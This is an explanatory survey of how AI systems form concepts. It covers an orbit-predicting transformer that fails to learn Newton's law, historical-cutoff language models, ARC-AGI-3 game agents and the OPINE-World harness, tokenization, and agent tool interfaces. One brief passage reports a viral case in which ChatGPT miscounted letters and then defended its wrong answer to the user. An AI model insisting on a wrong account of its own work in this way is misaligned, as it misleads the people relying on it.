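Vafa and colleagues tested the orbit network more directly by fine-tuning it to predict force. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of our solar system's planets, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

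For comparison, a simple program received the true state and based its answers on the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the program's predictions in all five galaxies.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the galaxies were drawn at random from the same test data, so they did not differ systematically. More likely, no short formula fits the network's predictions, and the search fitted different noise each time. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law.

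The simple program also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, which varied up to 10,000-fold in the simulations. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and the masses can be inferred from their orbits. The results were nearly identical, and the formula for this network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ. Missing information about masses therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure.

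In a smaller test, they gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the size of the force at ten of those positions. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Within one system only the distance changes, so anyone who recognised the outcomes as forces could calculate all the others from a single one. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although their training text must have contained Newton's law many times. They had the concept but did not connect it to these numbers. (All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones may well do better.)

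### How positions are encoded and how much history the network sees

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the causes of the failure and tried three changes to the training.

Liu and colleagues started with the 7,000 bins. At the start of training, the symbols for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. They examined the network that Vafa and colleagues released and found that the best linear readout of its symbols explained only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Such a distorted map would make it hard for the network to compute distances, and therefore a force that depends on distance. Fewer, wider bins gave a better map but less precise predictions. Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the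 need to learn a map.

With ordinary numbers, small errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away, because each prediction became part of the input for the next. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network better at correcting its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins at every dataset size tested.

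Even then, the network did not settle on forces. What made the difference was the number of past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues checked how well a linear readout of the network's internal activity could recover the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse:

| Past positions available | Variation in force recovered | Variation in the ellipse's shape recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
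| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Suppose a planet has moved five units to the right since the last reading. With nothing pulling on it, it would move another five by the next one. It actually ends up slightly nearer the sun than that, and the difference is the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute this difference from where the planet is, but a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as Kepler might have done.

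Liu and colleagues used simpler data than the original experiment. Every planet orbited the same star, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the stars had different masses. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, which is needed to work out the star's mass, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately. The linear readout also shows only that the force can be recovered from the network's activity, not that the network would use it to answer a new question, which is what the original probe was meant to test.

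People made all three changes. Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations require no more. Choosing by prediction error would have favored a longer history, since the network with 100 positions predicted better. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. So a transformer can represent a force, but training it to predict orbits did little to favor this until people removed the information it needed to fit an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

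### Language models with a historical cut-off

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much larger test of the same kind. Researchers would train a language model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Several groups have built models that could be tested this way. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900. A later version, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. The largest of these models in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on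 260 billion tokens from before 1931 and describe it in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

The results in physics have been weak. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reported in September that Hla had given his model descriptions of effects already known by 1900, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once produced the hypothesis that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and its output mostly imitated the language of old physics texts.

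Levine and colleagues tested talkie on computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed it a few example Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In its best-known success, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. So talkie could make some use of a notation that appeared only in its prompt.

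These failures are weak evidence about what stronger models could do. On the harder part of a grade-school science test, Luo and colleagues found that Hla's 1900 model got 23.9% of the questions right, about the same as guessing among four options, and talkie got 35.6%. A system that cannot answer school science questions is unlikely to discover relativity, whatever its architecture. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough historical text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was far weaker than the systems that settled open problems in mathematics in 2026.

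### Checking for later text

A historical model is useful for this test only if its training data contains no text from after its cut-off date. To check for such leaks, Luo and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The probability fell around the cut-off dates for the historical models but stayed roughly flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model.

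This rise does not prove a clean cut-off, however. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a cut-off in 1840, measured surprise year by year on histories compiled after that date. Surprise also rose for other models trained on older text whose data did not stop in 1840, including one whose training collection contained the test text.

Another check for leaks is to ask the model about events after its cut-off. talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of the events before its cut-off and none after it. When the judge ignored dates, talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of the later events, or about nine. TypewriterLM's best score for earlier events was only 6.2%, so its low score for later ones is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because it may also fail to recall leaked text.

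Both models contain later information. talkie's creators found that it contained facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a publication that the library had dated by the year its series began. Modern text-recognition software can insert modern facts into the text it produces from scans of old books. talkie's conversational training also used current Claude models. A single editor's footnote about curved space could spoil the relativity test, and questions about historical events would probably not reveal that the footnote was in the training data.

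### Having a reason to form the concept

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them. There were too few observations for general relativity to emerge as a statistical pattern, and nobody can deduce premises from something more basic. Zahavy thinks models lack abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain an observation.

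The scarcity of data shows that counting patterns is not enough, but "structurally incapable" is too strong. The agent with the keyring used abduction on a small scale when it revised its idea of why a tool worked. But it had a clear failure to explain, whereas physicists in 1911 had to decide which of many small discrepancies deserved a new theory. Hla made that decision for the model in the prompts, which even included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration.

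A difficult proof may also give a system a reason to form new concepts. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, told reporters that the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture was real conceptual progress. According to 张, he said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature.

Accurate prediction alone is a weaker reason, as the orbit network shows. 张 describes a proposal to judge AI systems by how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as by their accuracy. By that standard, computing the star's pull is better than continuing the circle, even before anything stops a planet, because one law covers every orbit, while continuing the circle requires a new circle for each planet.

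## ARC-AGI-3: agents in worlds with unknown objects and goals

The orbit network could predict well with the wrong concepts because it never had to act on them. An agent that uses its model to choose actions may fail if the model has the wrong concepts. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games, tests such agents in worlds they have not seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released it in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning.

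*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes turn-based games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. At each turn, the player sees the grid, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The keys have numbers instead of names, and their effects differ from game to game. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics.

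The designers fixed the interface but left the ontology largely open. The games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes knowing that objects persist and collide, that shapes can rotate, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

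Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and uses 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and rely on many mechanics that the public ones lack, so scores on different sets are not comparable.

### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took. For each level the agent completes,

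level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. The baseline is roughly the median among people who finished the level on their first attempt. If people needed 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, for a total of 21. An agent's score on a game can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to the levels it completed. An agent that completes the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that finishes all six levels in twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so an agent that scores 25% has not necessarily finished a quarter of them.

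Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for an hour or simulate a million moves before it acts.

### Correct observations in a false model

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. The next models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs and the models' reasoning. In the most common failure, a model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked. In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to copy a target picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. By its sixth move, Opus had worked out which key turned the bucket and which one dipped it, but it never connected these two facts and scored zero.

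Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. The models adopted the familiar game's ontology and wasted actions on objects that were not there.

An agent can even win a level with a false model of the game. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. In the same game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but did not stick with this idea long enough to build a plan on it.

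### OPINE-World

In July, a harness appeared that has a language model revise its ontology during play. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, describe an agent that keeps three linked accounts of each game:

- Notes in plain language list the objects, their types and properties, and possible goals. An object can be provisional here, and a note can record a suspicion, such as that a certain colour may matter.
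- A Bayesian record counts what happened to each type of object after each action, in each local context.
- A Python program turns the coloured cells into a list of objects, predicts the effect of each action, and searches for a sequence of actions that wins.

The program has to reproduce every move in the agent's history. If it gets one wrong, a language model rewrites the program, using the failure as a counterexample. The harness rejects any program that looks up the answers in the history. Occasionally, another language model checks the code for rules that fit only one level's layout.

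Once the program fits the history and predicts a way to win, the agent tries it. In the game sp80, the agent predicted that filling three cups would complete the level. It filled all three but got no reward, so it gave up that goal and looked for another.

If the program finds no way to win, the agent explores, and the Bayesian record helps it choose where. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation must always have the same effect. Suppose that the agent has pressed "right" ten times, and the player's character moved six times and stayed put four times. The description of the situation must be missing something. A likely candidate is whether there is a wall to the right:

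| Situation | Moved | Stayed put | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presses of "right" | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| No wall to the right | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Wall to the right | 0 | 4 | 0.65 |

Uncertainty is the entropy of the outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, which keeps a result seen in only a few tries from being treated as certain. The split lowers the average uncertainty from 0.98 to 0.59. The harness accepts a split if it lowers the average by at least 0.05 and one of the new groups has at least three observations, nearly all with the same outcome.

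Sometimes the agent has grouped objects into the wrong type. If it has put movable blocks and fixed walls in one type, pushing will move some members and not others, and the agent has to split the type. A missing property can produce the same mixed counts, so the harness tries out possible distinctions, such as what lies next to the object or where on it the agent clicked. The language model can also propose a distinction by writing a short Python function, which the harness tests against the counts. The rewritten program must then reproduce the whole history again.

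Like a predictive check on a learner whose hypotheses leave out the truth, the mixed counts can reveal that the agent's model is inadequate. They also indicate which type and action to look at. Not every repair gives the agent a new ontology. An agent that can represent walls and positions can already express "wall to the right", just as the household robot could already express "cold room". In a game called g50t, however, the effect of a move depends on earlier moves, so no property of the current picture is enough to predict it. The agent's program for this game keeps a history of movements, which is a bigger change, like adding places to the model of a robot that had only its current readings.

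### One game: ft09

In ft09, the grid contains tiles and special squares next to them. Clicking a tile changes it to the next colour in a fixed order. Each part of a special square shows the colour that the tile on that side should have, and the player wins when every tile has the right colour. The player can click any of 4,096 cells and does not know at first that the special squares are instructions.

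On level 6, clicking a tile also changes the tile above it. A program that changes only the clicked tile now fails the history check. The Bayesian record also becomes mixed, because unclicked tiles sometimes change. Splitting the cases by whether the agent clicked the tile below makes the counts consistent.

The agent needs this relation between tiles in order to plan. Suppose a column has three white tiles, the only colours are black and white, and the agent wants only the bottom tile to be black. Clicking the bottom tile also turns the middle one black. Clicking the middle tile turns it white again but turns the top one black, so the agent has to click the top one as well. An agent that treats each tile separately would keep undoing its own changes.

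The notes for ft09 also include ideas the agent has not confirmed, for example that grey might be a neutral colour on some levels. The program can't represent an unconfirmed idea like this because it has to make one definite prediction for every move.

### What each part contributes

On the 25 public games, OPINE-World raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. The Claude agent finished 20 games and the GPT agent finished 21, both without access to the internet or the games' source code.

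Courtis and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Without the Bayesian record, Opus's score fell to 58.2% and it finished 12 games. In the nine games where removing the record changed the number of levels completed, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced system discovered 449. Both could model nearly everything they had seen, so the reduced system mainly lacked evidence. In the game cn04, for example, it kept fitting the same pieces together in slightly different ways and left other interactions untested.

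Random exploration did not make up for the missing record. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66% and the version without the record scored 53%. When that version also went to a random object 10% of the time, it scored 39%.

The plain-language notes also seem to matter. In a test on five games with Opus at low reasoning effort, removing them cut the average score from 55.8% to 17.2%. Each version played each game only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

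Another test gave several versions the same 757 recorded moves from g50t and measured how well their programs predicted moves they had not seen. The full system got 83.9% right. The worst version, which had to write a separate set of rules for each type of object, got 64.4%. Many effects involve several objects at once, so a world can be made of objects without having separate rules for each one.

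A good division into objects also made the model easier to repair. When the researchers changed how one kind of door slid, the full system changed about five lines of its program on average, while a version that kept all its rules in a single function changed 314.

In the game tr87, the record also led the agent to spend actions on uncertainties that had nothing to do with winning. The system is expensive, costing $17,334 to play the 25 games with GPT-5.5.

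### From 30% to 100%

Meanwhile, models improved without specialised harnesses. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an official score of 30.2% in July. The previous record was 7.8%, which The Decoder attributes to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI objected to the official test harness because it discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of cd82, the paint game, when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard conditions exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

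When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private scores at several levels of reasoning effort:

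| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is partly because people had less reason to save actions. They earned a $5 bonus for each game they finished, and a typical attempt lasted only seven minutes. Still, once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. The main obstacle was finding the right model of the game, which was then comparatively easy to use.

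In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it did so with a provider adapter.

### What a harness can supply

Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness and much lower without it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the high score, but it contained no information about the games. It let Astra keep conclusions it had already reached, which people can do without special equipment. The gap between the two columns therefore measures how much Astra lost when it had to put everything worth remembering into its notes. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness.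 But a low score with that harness does not show that a model can't work out the objects and rules of an unfamiliar world.

OPINE-World supplies memory, but it also directs the agent to look for objects with types, count effects and treat inconsistent effects as a sign of a missing distinction. The language model still had to find the distinctions, but the designers had specified what a useful one would look like. Astra later did some of this unprompted in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, and later for moving patrols, and wrote a tool that compared its predictions with its observations.

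A harness can also contain knowledge of particular games. In one test before launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. The designers of that harness had worked with a few of the public games. On another game, bp35, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation therefore leaves public games out of its official scores, and it has released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying games played by humans.

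This makes some of the summer's results hard to interpret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported July scores on the public games for the systems Tycho (100%) and Retrodict (99.9%). In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% comes from the official test and the 100% from the public games.

The competition gives better evidence that a harness can help with games its designers have never seen. Tufa Labs won it in December with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize describes the team's leading entry in June as a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python.

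### Is an invented notation a new ontology?

Astra developed its own shorthand for the games. In s5i5, one of its plans reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The plan lists, in order, the changes to make to two mechanisms, which it identifies by their colours, 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the position of a rotating hub, the length of each mechanism, and which cell to click to operate it. Opus 5 had already described some games in algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections.

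Astra's notes are good evidence that it had found an ontology for s5i5 because of what the symbols refer to, not because of the shorthand itself. Its input was a grid of coloured cells, and nobody had told it that the cells of colour 8 formed a single thing with a length. But hubs, lengths and rotation are familiar concepts that Astra could have learned from human writing, so it discovered that they applied to this game without having to invent them.

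Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed the result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) thinks the main open question is how robust the ability is. One way to study this would be to change a length in Astra's notes and see whether its next moves change to match, which would show whether Astra plans with the notation or relies mainly on something else.

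### Worlds that people have already solved

ARC Prize points out that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. OPINE-World depends on the mechanics being deterministic. If it recorded flips of a fair coin, the counts would stay mixed, and the agent would keep looking for a distinction that did not exist. Courtis and colleagues expect that a version for worlds that involve chance would need to predict probabilities instead of single outcomes.

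The goals are also easier to handle than de Blanc's. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what completes a level, but the game signals whether it has succeeded. The agent can replace its whole ontology and still recognise success, because the signal stays the same. The robot with two lamps had no signal showing which lamp its owner meant.

Finally, the agent's list of actions is fixed from the start. It doesn't need more actions, since people have finished every game with the same grid and keys. An agent that gets stuck can therefore be sure that a better idea, or a better choice of what to try next, would be enough. The household robot in the damp bathroom can't assume this, because it lacks a sensor it needs.

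## Tokens, screens and tools: the interface of language model agents

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 checked that every game could be won through their interface, but nobody checks this kind of thing for a language model agent working on somebody's computer. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text, and produces more tokens, one at a time. The agent's harness turns files, web pages and screenshots into input for the model and carries out the commands in its output. People designed both the tokens and the harness, but the agent can now rewrite much of the harness.

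### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to language. The algorithm starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Suppose the sample contains "berry" four times, "merry" three times, "beer" twice and "dry" once:

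| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | "berry" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | b · e · r · r · y |
| 1 | e + r | 9 | b · er · r · y |
| 2 | r + y | 8 | b · er · ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 7 | b · erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 4 | berry |

The sample has six different letters and each merge adds one symbol, so the vocabulary now has ten. The tokenizer applies the merges to new text in the same order, so it would split "merry" into "m" and "erry". Real tokenizers often start from the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, and make many thousands of merges. In an example from LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the model behind ChatGPT splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München".

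Tokens save computation. A token in Qwen3.8 covers about four bytes of English on average, so the model can write a text in about a quarter of the steps it would take letter by letter.

### Where the letters go

The model receives the token "berry" as its number in the vocabulary, here 10. It uses this number to look up a vector, a long list of values that training has adjusted. If someone asks how many r's are in "berry", the input doesn't contain the answer, because nothing about the number 10 indicates two r's. The designers could have shuffled the numbering before training and the model would have learned just as well. The model has to learn that token 10 contains two r's as a fact about that token, using evidence from training text in which people spell words out, mistype them and break them across lines.

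This is a milder problem than the damp bathroom. Byte-pair encoding is reversible, so two different texts always give different tokens, and the distinction does reach the model. A model that miscounts letters lacks a fact or a method, which more learning can supply. (Some older tokenizers changed capitals to small letters first, and no amount of learning could recover that distinction.)

The tokenizer also determines which texts a model treats as likely before training. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, each extra token makes a text 50,000 times less likely. The choice of programming language similarly affects AIXI's initial probabilities. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) calculates that an untrained model gives the highest probability to the multiple-choice answer with the fewest tokens.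 It also reports that untrained models compress English best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 symbols, and Hindi with only 504. Training can override these initial biases.

### Spelling and counting

Models from 2024 were better at counting letters than at locating them. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) found that GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 89% of words but found the position of its first or last occurrence about 64% of the time. Models made more position errors when the letter was inside a longer token. Counting errors had little to do with how the tokenizer split the word and depended more on the word's length and how often the letter occurred.

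A model can also have the right count internally and still give the wrong answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for the count in a single step, on a test where the correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3. The models scored close to chance, and some answered "1" nearly every time. Yet a simple linear readout could recover the count from their earlier layers, and a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer.

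Reasoning models can avoid the problem by spelling a word out, which makes each letter its own token. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gave models a log of keystrokes and asked for the resulting text. GPT-5 solved all of these problems using about 1,000 tokens each, while GPT-4 used 22 and solved none. On text maps of the puzzle game Sokoban, where a single token can cover several squares, accuracy rose from 48% to 98%. But GPT-5 lined up the columns in only 36% of the tables it drew.

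Chatbots continue to make such mistakes in everyday use. In April 2026, the official ChatGPT account announced that it could finally count the r's in "strawberry", but TechRadar (2026) reported that users then found it miscounted the r's in "cranberry". *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video from September in which ChatGPT miscounted the e's in a word and defended its answer. These are anecdotes, but they are what one would expect if a model that does not spell a word out relies on letter counts it has learned separately for each word.

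Separate tokens do not make counting reliable either. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and lengthened the rows until the models stopped giving exact counts. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. One model counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with a different separator. Across 16 models and 11 encodings, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation and the encoding alone for 6%. Turning on reasoning did not change the median. Dai and Fan suggest that notes don't help because a model cannot tell which of many identical items a note refers to.

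### Arithmetic

Some tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. They divide 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 12345 into 123 and 45. The token "123" then stands for 1,230,000 in one number and 12,300 in the other, so a model adding the two numbers has to work out how their groups line up. If the groups start from the right, the numbers become 1, 234, 567 and 12, 345. The model can add 567 and 345, then 234 and 12, and get 1,246,912.

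*Tokenization counts* (2024) used commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right, which made them considerably more accurate at addition. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) changed the grouping without changing the text or the model's weights. Grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic on large numbers by 33%, and splitting words into single characters improved some text-editing and code tasks by up to 14%. The models had never trained on these groupings, so the usual format of their input had limited an ability they already had.

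### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no merged tokens, so every letter of an English word is a separate item in its input. Such models used to perform worse than models with merged tokens, and training one from scratch is expensive. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead converted existing models to byte-level ones in *Bolmo*. The work appeared in *Nature* in October 2026, and according to LMU Munich, the conversion costs less than 1% of the usual training.

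Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a version of Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. Here are some of the scores before and after:

| Task | With tokens | With bytes |
|---|---|---|
| English spelling and editing, average | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| The same, with reasoning | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Replacing a letter in an English word | 37.2% | 71.2% |
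| Swapping letters in an English word | 11.0% | 22.5% |
| Counting a character in Chinese text | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| Choosing a Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5% | 57.5% |

The model still fails most of the time at swapping letters, even though it now receives them all. The last row shows a cost of the change. The original model had often been able to attach a pronunciation to a single token, but the converted model had to learn it again from the three bytes that encode a character. The new model also writes Chinese at about a quarter of the speed. (Its extra training included a dictionary of Chinese characters, so bytes may not deserve all the credit for the gains in Chinese.)

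To save time, many byte-level models pool bytes into larger units in their early layers. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) found that this pooling makes them worse at editing characters than models that work with bytes throughout. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on bytes without any built-in units. The networks developed their own units by collecting information about nearby text at certain positions, and they outperformed token-based models as model size increased. These networks learn how to divide text into chunks as part of their ontology, instead of having designers fix the division in the interface.

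### Images and screens

Models that accept images usually cut them into square patches and turn each patch into a vector. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 768 numbers, which can fit without loss into a vector of several thousand values. Similar patches start with similar vectors, whereas the vectors for "berry" and "berries" start out unrelated.

More of the loss comes from shrinking the image beforehand to reduce the number of patches. A screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels makes 32,400 patches. Shrinking it to 1,280 by 720 leaves 3,600, and each new pixel is the average of nine old ones. A black line one pixel wide turns light grey, and letters 12 pixels high shrink to four, which may be too few to tell an 8 from a B. Two screens that differ only in such a detail can produce the same small image, and the agent then cannot tell them apart by reasoning, though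 it can with a zoom command that sends part of the screen at full resolution. Screenshots also miss anything that appears and disappears between them, such as a warning that lasts two seconds.

Text preserves some distinctions that are lost in a screenshot. The Latin letter "a" and a Cyrillic letter look identical in many fonts, and fraudsters use this to imitate web addresses. A sharper screenshot would not help, but an agent that can copy the address as text can run a one-line program that prints the characters' codes, 97 for the Latin letter and 1072 for the Cyrillic one. A screenshot can also show that a pop-up is covering a button when the page's source code gives no sign of it. Agents therefore benefit from having both text and screenshots. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software projects that require them to write code and operate the screen within the same task.

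### Commands and feedback

An agent's commands, and what it gets back from them, can matter as much as its input format. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, tested this on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. They had GPT-4 Turbo work with an ordinary Linux shell, in which a programmer types commands, and then with an interface they had designed for language models. It displayed 100 lines of a file at a time, listed search results briefly, and rejected any edit that broke the syntax of the code. They also changed individual features. These are the results on 300 problems:

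| Interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No search command | 15.7% |
| No syntax check | 15.0% |
| Whole file displayed at once | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Ordinary Linux shell | 11.0% |

With the designed interface, the agent solved 12.5% of the full benchmark, a record at the time. It did worse with an awkward search command than with none, because it tended to go through every result and use up its budget. It was also less successful when the interface displayed the whole file, even though this gave it more information.

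Both interfaces gave the agent access to the same files and programs. In Bird and colleagues' terms for sensors, the new commands were words made from existing letters. The commands made useful actions shorter and their results easier to read, but an agent with only the shell could have done the same things.

Stronger models need less of this help. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes mini-SWE-agent, a later harness that provides only a shell and leaves the model to combine its commands. With this harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The 2024 test used a different set of problems, but the difference in scores is far too large for that to explain. The harness still matters in other settings, such as ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games and robots controlled by language models.

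### Tool menus and the Model Context Protocol

Many harnesses give the model a set of tools, and the prompt lists each tool's name, description and required inputs. For the household robot, one tool might be `read_temperature`, which takes the name of a room as its input. To use it, the model writes the tool's name and "bedroom" in a set format. The harness recognises the format, reads the thermometer, and adds "15 °C" to the model's input.

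Developers used to write a separate connection between each application and each service. With 10 applications and 100 services, that could mean 1,000 connections. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for these connections, which reduces the work to 110 pieces of software, one for each application and each service. The service runs a program called a server. When an application connects, it requests the server's list of tools and passes their descriptions to the model. If the model chooses a tool, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. A server can notify the application that its list has changed, so an agent may gain or lose tools during a task.

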